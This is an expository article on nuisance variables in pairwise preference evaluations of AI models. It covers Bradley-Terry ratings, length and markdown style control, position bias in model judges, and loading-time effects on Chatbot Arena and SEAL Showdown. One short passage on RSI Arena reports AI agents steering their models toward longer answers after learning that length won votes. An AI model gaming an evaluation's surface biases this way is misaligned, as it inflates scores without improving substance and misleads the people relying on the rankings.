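# Nuisance variables other than length in pairwise preference evaluations of AI models

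## How pairwise evaluations work and what can distort them

In a pairwise preference evaluation, a judge reads two answers to the same prompt, usually without knowing which AI model wrote which, and picks the better one. After thousands of verdicts, a statistical model turns the wins and losses into a strength score for each AI model, and these scores are used to rank the models. Researchers and developers rely on the method for open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as a cover letter or advice about a lease. Its weakness is that it records which answer won but not why. An answer can win because of its substance, meaning what it says and how well it serves the request, or because of its headings, its tone or its place on the screen.

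### Who judges, and what people do with the verdicts

The best-known pairwise evaluation is Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at Berkeley opened in 2023 and that a company called Arena now runs. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collects comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading rubric, while anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard listed 427 models, based on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

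Crowd voters cost little, but nobody knows how carefully they read, so developers also pay annotators to judge assigned pairs under written guidelines. That is slow and expensive, and language models now do much of the judging. A model judge receives the prompt and both answers and is told to choose between them. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has a fixed set of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model both answer each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average probability is the model's win rate. Some evaluators now use several judges. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each pairwise comparison in one of its tests from a panel of three models, each made by a different company, so that no single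 model family's preferences decide the result.

A reward model is trained on preference data to score answers, so it is a step further removed from the human reader. Its developers take pairs that people or other models have already judged and adjust the network until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. The reward model can then score millions of new answers. This makes it useful for evaluation and especially for training, where the AI model under development is rewarded for high-scoring answers. Whatever influenced the original judges can also influence the reward model's scores. If annotators tended to prefer bold text, the reward model is likely to score answers with bold text higher.

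The verdicts have three main uses. The most visible is ranking models on public leaderboards. Research papers also cite them as evidence that a method works. For example, *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference optimisation (training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), evaluates its models on AlpacaEval. Developers also use the results when developing their products. Arena's *FAQ* describes companies entering unreleased models under codenames and testing many variants before choosing one to release.

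*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put a single set of votes to all of these uses. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and visitors at a conference and online compared the results. The votes produced a ranking and supported the paper's findings. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes in the first round, and some agents then encouraged longer responses.

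### From votes to a score

Most leaderboards compute their scores with the Bradley-Terry model. As Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each AI model gets one number, its strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference:

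P(A beats B) = sigmoid(βA − βB)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If two models are equally strong, the difference βA − βB is zero, and A's chance of winning is sigmoid(0), or one half. In general, βA − βB is the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. It is an ordinary logistic regression whose only inputs are the names of the two models.

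Chatbot Arena at first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS (2023), the group then running the site, announced a switch to Bradley-Terry in a post also titled *Chatbot Arena*. It reasoned that most AI models, unlike chess players, stay the same from one game to the next, and that it had the full record of games to work from. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

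Strengths on the log-odds scale are small numbers, so leaderboards stretch them onto something like the chess scale:

points = 1000 + 400·β / ln 10

The factor 400/ln 10, about 174, makes a gap of 400 points equal to tenfold odds of winning.

| Difference in log-odds | Expected share of votes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 52 |
| 0.576 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 174 |
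| 2.303 | 90.9% | 400 |

The starting value of 1000 is arbitrary because only the differences between ratings are meaningful. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), for example, uses 1500. Differences between ratings can be compared only within a single fit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate ratings for each evaluator and warns that two judges can give a model the same rating without having the same preferences.

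The basic equation has no term for features of the answers themselves. If judges respond to a model's usual writing style, the model's β includes that effect along with everything the model does well.

### A lead made of headings

A nuisance variable is a feature of an answer or of the test that affects verdicts but is not what the evaluator set out to measure. Suppose someone asks two models how to renew a passport, and both list the same documents, fee and waiting time. Model A uses headings and puts the key terms in bold, while model B writes a plain paragraph. If judges choose A's answer more often, and the evaluator wanted to know which model gives better information, formatting is a nuisance variable.

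Its effect on a ranking is easy to work out. Let A and B be equal in substance on every prompt, and let A's heavier formatting add 0.3 to its log-odds of winning. Then A wins with probability sigmoid(0.3), or about 57% of the time. A fit that knows only the models' names has to explain those wins by strength, and it places A ahead by 400 × 0.3 / ln 10, about 52 points. For a sense of scale, the first ten models on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November 2026 lay within 26 points of one another, from 1,527 down to 1,501. (Arena's default ranking already adjusts for some formatting, so that spread is what remains after adjustment.)

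Collecting more votes does not correct this error. A 95% confidence interval for A's share would run from roughly 54% to 60% after 1,000 votes, and from about 57.1% to 57.7% after 100,000. The interval narrows around the same wrong answer because it reflects only chance in which votes came in, not what the voters were responding to.

*RSI Arena* contains a real case of about half this size. For reference, its organisers also ranked NVIDIA's own assistant, which was trained from the same base model as the agent-trained models. On the raw votes, the assistant led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161. When Huang and colleagues included answer length and formatting in the regression, the two scored 1,095 and 1,094. As far as a regression can separate these effects, almost all of the assistant's lead came from length and formatting. The raw ranking alone would have suggested that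 NVIDIA's training still had an edge with users.

Whether a shift of this size matters depends on how far apart the models are. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested pairwise rankings on five benchmarks with known answers. The study turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones and had a fairly weak model pick whichever of two answers it was more confident was correct. The resulting ranking disagreed with the accuracy ranking on only 6 to 9% of model pairs on four of the benchmarks, and on 20% on the fifth, a test of factual recall. Adjusting for style and for the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings little, even though in almost 60% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, which left the judge with little but surface features to go on.

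This is good evidence that nuisance variables do not outweigh large differences in ability. The evidence is limited, though, because the questions had correct answers, the prompt directed the judge towards correctness, and the study included only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point. Disputes over pairwise results mostly concern close contests on open-ended prompts, where 52 points is a large difference.

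### Confounders and mediators

The usual remedy is to measure the suspect feature and add it to the regression as a covariate, so that the fit can separate the feature's association with the verdict from model strength. In the passport example, the analyst would count headings and bold phrases in every answer. With enough answers in which each model's formatting varies, the fit would attribute the 0.3 to formatting and rate A and B equally. Arena calls this style control. Whether the adjustment is fair depends on how the feature relates to quality.

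Formatting is a confounder when it is linked both to which model wrote the answer and to the verdict, so ignoring it distorts the comparison. For example, if model A uses more headings than model B and judges like headings, A gains votes for reasons other than substance. Both links are necessary. If the evaluation website put random phrases in bold regardless of which model wrote them, the bold text would still sway individual votes, but over many votes it would favour neither model.

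A mediator is a variable through which real quality affects the verdict. If a prompt asks for a comparison of four phone contracts, a good answer may have a heading for each contract because its writer saw that the reader would want to look them up one at a time. The headings make the answer more useful, so an analyst who adjusts for them removes credit that the model earned. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) makes the same argument about length. A longer answer may be more complete, so controlling for length can "remove useful quality signal, not just bias".

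Formatting that improves an answer and formatting that only sways the judge can look alike in the data. In both cases, one model uses more headings and wins more often, and the regression returns a positive coefficient for headings. Most real formatting probably does some of each. The literature also uses causal terms loosely, and the same paper may call a variable a confounder on one page and a mediator on another. Strictly speaking, any feature that a model puts into its answer is a mediator, because it lies on the causal path from model to verdict. The analyst needs to know whether the feature affects the verdict at least partly by improving the answer.

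Whether a feature is a nuisance depends on what someone wants to measure. A company predicting which assistant its customers will choose has no reason to remove the effect of headings, since the customers will see them. But that effect should be removed when a researcher claims that a training method makes answers more accurate or more honest. Some evaluators avoid the problem by asking separate questions. In *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis has judges compare two documents once for the quality of the analysis and once for which is "more professionally presented".

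### Length as the precedent

Length was the first nuisance variable to get a statistical adjustment in a widely used evaluation. AlpacaEval's designers had randomised the order of the two answers from the start but had left length alone, because the human judges in their data had similar biases. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, responded by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

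P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(strength difference + length term + instruction term)

In Dubois and colleagues' regression, the length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when that difference is large. The instruction term accounts for prompts that the baseline finds harder or easier. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate, which estimates what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. Before the adjustment, telling a version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though on 38 models that gain fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07), and Arena's voters may also favor longer answers. The adjustment also made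 it possible to raise the score by shortening weak answers. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted one was 25.9%. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. They noted that the same regression could include other biases as extra features, such as a preference for lists or for the judge's own writing. Arena's style control later adapted the method to the Bradley-Terry model.

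## The order in which answers are shown

Order is easier to control than length because the evaluator chooses which answer the judge reads first, while the length of an answer depends on the model that wrote it. Order is a confounder only if one model appears first more often than the other. If each model appears first equally often, neither gains overall, though order may still determine many individual verdicts.

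### The early tests

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested three model judges on pairs of similar answers. They used their benchmark, MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. On most of the remaining pairs, the judges chose whichever answer came first, even though the prompt told them to avoid position bias. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, so part of its preference for the first answer had been a preference for the name "Assistant A".

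Two answers from the same model are a hard test of consistency. When GPT-4 compared answers from different models, its consistency was 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, which were close in ability, and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency was also higher on math and coding questions (86%) than on writing (42%) or the humanities (36%).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared Vicuna-13B, an open model, with ChatGPT on 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, so an evaluator who used a single order could have reported that Vicuna was either much worse or much better than ChatGPT. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% when shown first and 23.8% when shown second. Against a weaker model, Alpaca-13B,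 Vicuna won 92.5% in both positions with GPT-4 as the judge.

ChatGPT's preference for the second slot is odd, because GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had favoured the first slot in Zheng and colleagues' test. The two teams used different prompts and answers, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the set-up as well as the judge.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extended the work to 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgements, using three measures:

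- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees the same prompt several times.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which it prefers the same answer in both orders. If the judge must choose a winner, the remaining share is the flip rate.
- Preference fairness runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to +1 for one that always picks the second, with 0 meaning no lean.

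Shi and colleagues found that random variation did not explain the order effects of capable judges, and that the same judge could favour the first slot on one task and the second on another. The effects depended heavily on the gap in quality between the answers and little on the length of the prompt. Their method probably overstates the role of quality, because they calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie. A judge that often changes its verdict when the order is swapped therefore makes any two models look close in quality. Zheng and colleagues' result with LLaMA-13B also suggests that the quality gap matters, and it does not have this problem.

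Repeating an identical prompt does not reveal an order effect, because a judge can favour the same slot every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest score (0.992) but was also among the most position-biased judges.

### Net preference and flip rate

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on whether order still matters. In *Judging the Judges* (not the paper by Shi and colleagues with the same main title), Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and let them call a tie. For every judge, the share of verdicts for the answer shown first minus the share for the answer shown second was at most 0.04, and Soumik called position bias negligible.

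*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different figure, with judges' flip rates ranging from 24% to 53% when they had to pick a winner. Four models each summarised the same 200 *Guardian* science articles, which gave six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 in total. The researchers kept each summary to about a tenth of its article's length so that length could not settle the comparison, and four judges compared each pair in both orders.

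A judge can have no net preference for either slot and still often change its preferred answer when the order is reversed. For example, a judge might see 100 pairs in both orders and pick the first slot both times on 20 pairs, the second slot both times on another 20, and the same answer both times on the remaining 60. The first slot then wins 100 of the 200 verdicts, 60 from the consistent pairs and 40 from the others, so the net preference is zero. But the preferred answer changed with the order on 40 of the 100 pairs, which is a flip rate of 40%.

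Zarei and colleagues' data include a case much like this one. They also varied the prompt layout, placing the article before or after the two summaries. The table gives percentages of the 1,200 pairs. The last column is the first-slot figure minus the second-slot figure.

| Judge | Position of article | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | Net preference for first slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
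| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52 | 1 | 53 | +51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7 | 26 | 33 | −18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 11 | 17 | 28 | −7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10 | 36 | 46 | −26 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15 | 12 | 27 | +4 |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8 | 40 | 49 | −32 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19 | 6 | 25 | +13 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11 | 12 | 24 | −1 |

With the article after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b had almost no net preference for either slot, but it still changed its verdict on 24% of pairs when the summaries swapped places. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in about 76% of its verdicts. If an evaluator always showed one of two equal models first, that preference would give the model an apparent rating lead of nearly 200 points. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, so moving the article can reverse the direction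 of the bias.

Some flips are random. When the researchers sent GPT-OSS-120b identical prompts again, it changed about 15% of its verdicts, so many of its flips would probably have occurred without any swap. GPT-4o-mini changed fewer than 2% of its verdicts in the same test, but its flip rate stayed near 46% in each run, so the order was causing its flips.

The choice of answers also helps to explain why the two studies' results differ. Identical answers are easy to call a tie, and Zheng and colleagues' judges always did so, but they were often inconsistent on answers that were merely similar. Soumik's judges also responded to order when the answers differed. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, judging in both orders turned roughly 8% to 17% from a win into a tie, depending on the judge. Soumik calls this position sensitivity to distinguish it from a net bias.

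Other recent tests have found the same pattern. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is statistically compatible with an even split, but that 24 of the questions individually showed a significant order effect. Smaller judges can be much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct failed to reverse its verdict on 76% of 1,120 pairs when the order changed, compared with 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

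### Random order, swapping and an intercept

To compare the remedies, suppose a judge sees answers from models A and B to 100 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. It prefers A both times on 40 prompts and B both times on 20. On the other 40, it picks the same position both times, so its preferred model changes with the order.

The easiest remedy is to randomise the order before each comparison. On average, A then wins half of the 40 slot-driven pairs, for a total share of 60%, whichever slot the judge favours. This removes the systematic advantage without requiring extra comparisons, but the individual verdicts on those 40 pairs remain arbitrary. Random slot assignment alone would typically move A's share about three points above or below 60%.

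Judging every pair twice, once with A first and once with B first, removes that source of chance. The evaluator then matches the slot chosen in each verdict to the model shown there. The second judgment doubles the cost but also lets the evaluator measure the flip rate. If the aim is just a more precise win rate, the money may be better spent on new prompts. In this example, judging 100 prompts twice gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, while judging 200 different prompts once each in random order gives 3.5. Swapping is more useful when the set of questions is fixed, as with MT-Bench.

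The evaluator must then decide how to count the 40 pairs on which the two verdicts disagree. Zheng and colleagues call these ties, awarding a win only if an answer wins in both orders. If a tie counts as half a win, A's share is again 60%, equivalent to a lead of 70 points. If the evaluator discards these pairs instead, A wins 40 of the remaining 60, or 67%, and the lead grows to 120 points. A report should state which rule the evaluator used, because counting ties includes the disputed pairs as evidence that the models are close, while discarding them limits the result to prompts on which the judge could tell the models apart.

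In Soumik's results, the tie rule raised agreement with human annotators on MT-Bench, where the annotators had called 24% of the pairs ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement rose from 63.5% to 68.2%, and the other four judges gained three points or less. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, agreement fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The scoring partly explains the drop. A judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped is right in one of the two orders, so a single call on that pair is scored as correct half the time on average. The tie rule records the pair as a tie, which is always scored as wrong because LLMBar has no ties.

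Wang and colleagues averaged the judge's scores over both orders instead of declaring ties. Compared with making the same number of calls in a single random order, this raised agreement with the human majority from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. On 80 questions, the gain is between one and three questions. Their more important finding was that GPT-4's conflicting verdicts were concentrated on pairs it had scored nearly equally.

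The remaining remedy is statistical. An evaluator who has recorded the slots can add an intercept, γ, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(model shown first wins) = sigmoid(γ + β of the first model − β of the second)

The intercept works like home advantage in a sports ranking. If γ is 0.2, the model shown first wins 55% of the time against an equally strong model. This remedy needs no extra judgements, but each model has to appear in both slots. If A always came first against B, the fit could not separate A's strength from its position advantage.

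An intercept γ corrects only the average preference for one slot. In the earlier example with a 40% flip rate and no net preference, γ would be zero and correct nothing. With several judges, a single intercept can also hide opposite biases, since one judge's preference for the first slot may cancel another's for the second. If the order is random, adding γ will usually change the ranking very little, though its estimated size is a useful check on the judges.

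### Giving the judge an "Equal" option

A judge that must pick a winner cannot call a pair equal. When Zarei and colleagues repeated their comparisons with an "Equal" option, the judges picked the same slot in both orders less often in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But the total share of pairs on which the order changed the verdict rose in six of the eight, because the judges often called a pair equal in one order and chose a winner in the other. With the article first, the share of pairs on which GPT-5-mini picked the same slot in both orders fell from 27% to 13%, but it called another 26% of pairs equal in only one order.

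DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its flip rate with the article first rose from 53% to 70%, so the new wording in the prompt alone changed its choices between the two summaries.

The "Equal" option worked better when the judge first wrote separate notes on each summary, covering factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The judge then compared the pair on each criterion using those notes. Together, the notes and the "Equal" option reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65%, relative to comparing on the same criteria without either.

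Much of this reduction came from judges declining to choose. They answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini did choose in both orders, it still picked the answer in the same position 42% to 51% of the time. The reduction was also measured against a baseline that asked about separate criteria, which had itself increased disagreement in most settings. Compared with the original forced choice about overall preference, the full procedure lowered disagreement in seven settings but raised it from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgements, so their results don't show whether the steadier verdicts were also more accurate.

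For two models of similar quality, the procedure mostly replaces arbitrary wins with ties. The results then reflect more accurately what the judge can distinguish, but the evaluator will need many more prompts to establish which model is better.

### Order effects in human voters

Much less is known about order effects in human judges. A person who has compared two answers may remember them, so showing that person the same pair in reverse order is not a clean test. Most human data therefore show the net preference for a slot but not the flip rate. Votes on Compar:IA, a French government arena, split almost evenly between the two slots. This is evidence against a large net preference, but some voters could favour one slot while others favour the other.

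Careless voters can produce an order effect. One volunteer in a small study by Soumik chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because Soumik had randomised the slots, the votes split 14 for answers with markdown formatting and 16 for plain prose, adding noise rather than a false preference for either style. Soumik noticed the pattern and excluded the volunteer. A public arena with only a few votes from each person would have trouble identifying and excluding such voters.

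The layout of the answers may matter too. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers inside a code editor, which showed two suggested completions, one above the other. Programmers pressed tab to accept the top one or shift+tab to accept the bottom one, so the top completion was easier to accept and was also the one most people would read first. Chi and colleagues randomised the order to keep this from favouring any model. They also waited for both completions to finish before displaying either, so that a faster model would not have its completion shown first. They gathered 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, with a median of seven seconds between display and vote.

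Their regression codes the model in the top position as +1 and the one at the bottom as −1, so an intercept would measure the advantage of the top position. Their published equation has no intercept, only the models' strengths, and they rely on random order for fairness. Over thousands of votes, random order should protect the ranking from a preference for the top position, but votes cast out of habit still pull the models' scores closer together.

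## Markdown and loading time on Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown

An evaluator can randomise the order of two answers but not their formatting, because each model tends to use headings, bold text and lists differently. If an arena shows the answers unedited, the evaluator can only measure these differences and adjust for them afterwards.

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard puzzled some of its users in August 2024. GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small and cheap model, shared sixth place with much larger models, and Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. That month, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced an adjustment for length and for markdown, the simple codes that a chat window displays as headings, bold text and lists.

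### The August 2024 regression

The adjustment adds a second group of terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(left answer wins) = sigmoid(Xβ + Zγ)

X identifies the two models in a battle. It has one entry per model on the leaderboard: +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. Multiplying X by the strengths β gives the left model's strength minus the right model's, exactly as in the basic model. Z holds four numbers that describe how the two answers differ in style, and γ holds a coefficient for each. (The previous section used γ for the slot intercept, which is a different quantity.) Written out, the log-odds of a win for the left answer are:

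β(left) − β(right) + γ₁·length + γ₂·headers + γ₃·bold + γ₄·lists

Length is the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The other three features are counts of markdown elements. One fit estimates all the model strengths (β) and style coefficients together. The leaderboard ranks the models on β alone, which estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

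The fit estimates γ from answers that are longer or more heavily formatted than usual for the model that wrote them. The same γ then determines how much credit each model loses for its usual style. The method therefore assumes that each extra unit of length sways voters equally, whether the model writes long answers habitually or only occasionally. It also assumes the effect is the same for every model, prompt and voter.

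The four features are proportional differences. If A and B stand for the two answers' token counts, or for their counts of headers, bold elements or lists, each feature starts as:

(A − B) / (A + B)

LMSYS chose this form because a fixed gap matters less between long answers than between short ones. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens are practically the same length, and the formula gives 20/1020, or 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens are also 20 apart, but one is twice as long, and the formula gives 20/60, or 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term uses the absolute gap, so it is the same in both cases.

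For markdown counts, the formula cannot distinguish light from heavy use when the other answer has none. An answer with one header scores 1 against an answer without headers, and so does an answer with fifteen. When neither answer has any, the formula is zero divided by zero, and the analyst has to supply a value, most naturally zero.

### Reading the coefficients

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different sets of covariates:

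| Covariates included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Raising e to the power of a logistic regression coefficient gives an odds ratio. For length, e^0.249 is about 1.28, so one extra unit of the length feature raises the odds of winning by 28%. Between two equally strong models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the equivalent of 43 rating points. One extra unit of the list feature raises the odds by 3%, or about five points.

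LMSYS rescaled the proportional differences to make the coefficients comparable, so a unit here is not one more token or one more list. LMSYS does not define the rescaling in the post, but if it used the usual division by the standard deviation, a unit is roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers.

The list coefficient is more than three times as large in the markdown-only fit, although the votes are the same. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, and voters favoured longer answers. Without a length term in the regression, part of the length effect shows up as an effect of lists. Once length is included, the list coefficient reflects comparisons between answers of similar length, and there the advantage of having more lists is small. For coefficients this small, the standard formula for an omitted variable is a fair approximation:

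0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32

Solving the equation gives 0.32, which means the length feature rises by about a third of a unit for each unit of the list feature, with headers and bold text held constant. Adding markdown to the fit lowers the length coefficient only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.249. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that the markdown effects were "second order".

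That conclusion applies to formatting at a fixed length. Adding a list of steps to an answer usually makes it longer, and the regression attributes the benefit of the extra words to length. The 0.031 figure therefore understates what a model could gain in practice by adding lists.

### Which models moved

The adjustment changed many of the ranks in the middle of the table but none at the top. The ranks below are for all prompts, and models can share a rank.

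| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell twelve places. Adjusting for length alone or markdown alone would have lowered it nine places, so the two adjustments largely overlap. GPT-4o-mini fell five places, and the markdown adjustment alone could account for all five. The shifts were similar on the prompts LMSYS classified as hard: Grok-2-mini went from 5th to 13th, GPT-4o-mini from 4th to 11th, Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for 1st. Llama-3.1-405B stayed 6th overall and gained one place on hard prompts, although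 the post's introduction says that it also rose substantially.

A small coefficient can still matter to a particular model. Adding markdown to the length adjustment moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 10th. The size of a model's correction depends on both the coefficient and how much its formatting differs from its opponents', so a model that writes unusually plain answers can gain noticeably. Where many models have almost the same score, even a small correction can move a model several places.

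In the adjusted ranking, the small models fell and the Claude models rose, which matched the impressions that had prompted the analysis. This is weak support for the method, because LMSYS knew about those impressions when it designed the adjustment. Testing whether the adjusted ranking tracks ability better requires a separate measure of ability.

### The randomised trials that LMSYS promised

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational, meaning that it did not assign styles at random. It gave step-by-step reasoning as an example of what can go wrong. Such reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so length is partly a mediator.

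A randomised trial would avoid such confounding. Arena could show the same answer with markdown to a random half of voters and as plain text to the rest. Any difference in win rate would have to come from the formatting, since nothing else had changed. LMSYS said it looked forward to running "prospective randomized trials" of length, markdown and other features.

Arena does not appear to have published any such trial. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, now credited to Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, is still on Arena's website with the same promise and no results. When Arena extended the method to emojis and tone in April 2025, it said the analysis "remains observational". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers updates up to late October 2026, lists no such trial either. The style coefficients are therefore still based on observational evidence, which LMSYS described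 as a first step.

### Loading time

Voters can also see how fast each model answers. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, measured this speed on its own arena. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which registered users talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally offers them a comparison, in which their current model and a second one answer the same message side by side, without names. Both answers appear as the models produce them, and the user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad".

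The regression has the same form as Arena's, with three style covariates: the differences in token count, number of markdown elements of any kind, and loading time. Scale AI uses plain differences, not proportions of the total. The regression also includes an intercept and an indicator for the model already in the conversation, which Scale AI calls the in-flow model.

Length was strongly associated with the votes. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. More heavily formatted answers also won more often. Surprisingly, answers that took longer to load did better, even with length and formatting in the same regression. Scale AI reports the direction of these effects and the resulting changes in rank, but not the coefficients, so readers cannot convert the loading-time effect into odds.

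Scale AI hypothesizes that users prefer slower responses because they subconsciously take the wait as a sign that the model is "thinking" more deeply and giving a more thorough answer, not because they enjoy waiting. If so, loading time is an almost pure nuisance variable, because a delay adds nothing to the text. Scale AI also acknowledges that something it did not measure could explain the correlation.

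One possible explanation is extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Several models on the leaderboard had a version with extended thinking, and these versions generally respond more slowly. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without it head to head and found that thinking helped on harder prompts but made little difference on easier ones. If a model also thinks longest on the questions where thinking helps most, its slower answers will win more often, whether or not the wait itself impresses users. Loading time would then be partly a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove some of the benefit of thinking.

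A delay caused by a busy server has no such link to quality. Scale AI could therefore test its hypothesis by delaying randomly chosen answers by a few seconds. It could also remove the problem by showing neither answer until both are complete, as Copilot Arena did for code completions.

The choice of adjustment affects the ranking. The table gives the ranks of selected models under each adjustment. Scale AI computes a model's rank by counting the models that are clearly better and adding one, so ties are common.

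| Model | No style adjustment | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

Before the adjustment, the thinking and non-thinking versions of Claude Opus 4.1 tied for second place. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version to 7th and the non-thinking version to 4th. On the published leaderboard, which uses all three adjustments, the thinking versions of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 score 26, 27 and 42 points lower than their non-thinking versions. Those gaps are evidence that thinking makes answers worse only if slow answers won because they were slow.

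The direct comparisons are better evidence on that question and support a milder conclusion. Most prompts on Showdown are conversational, while 12.4% involve coding and 4.0% reasoning, and extended thinking adds little to a casual exchange.

### Plain text from o3 and o4-mini

Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had a different handicap. When Scale AI accessed them through their APIs, they did not consistently format their answers in markdown. Scale AI could have instructed them to use it, but chose to show the raw output. Its chat window displayed other models' markdown as rich text, so users often compared plain text with formatted text.

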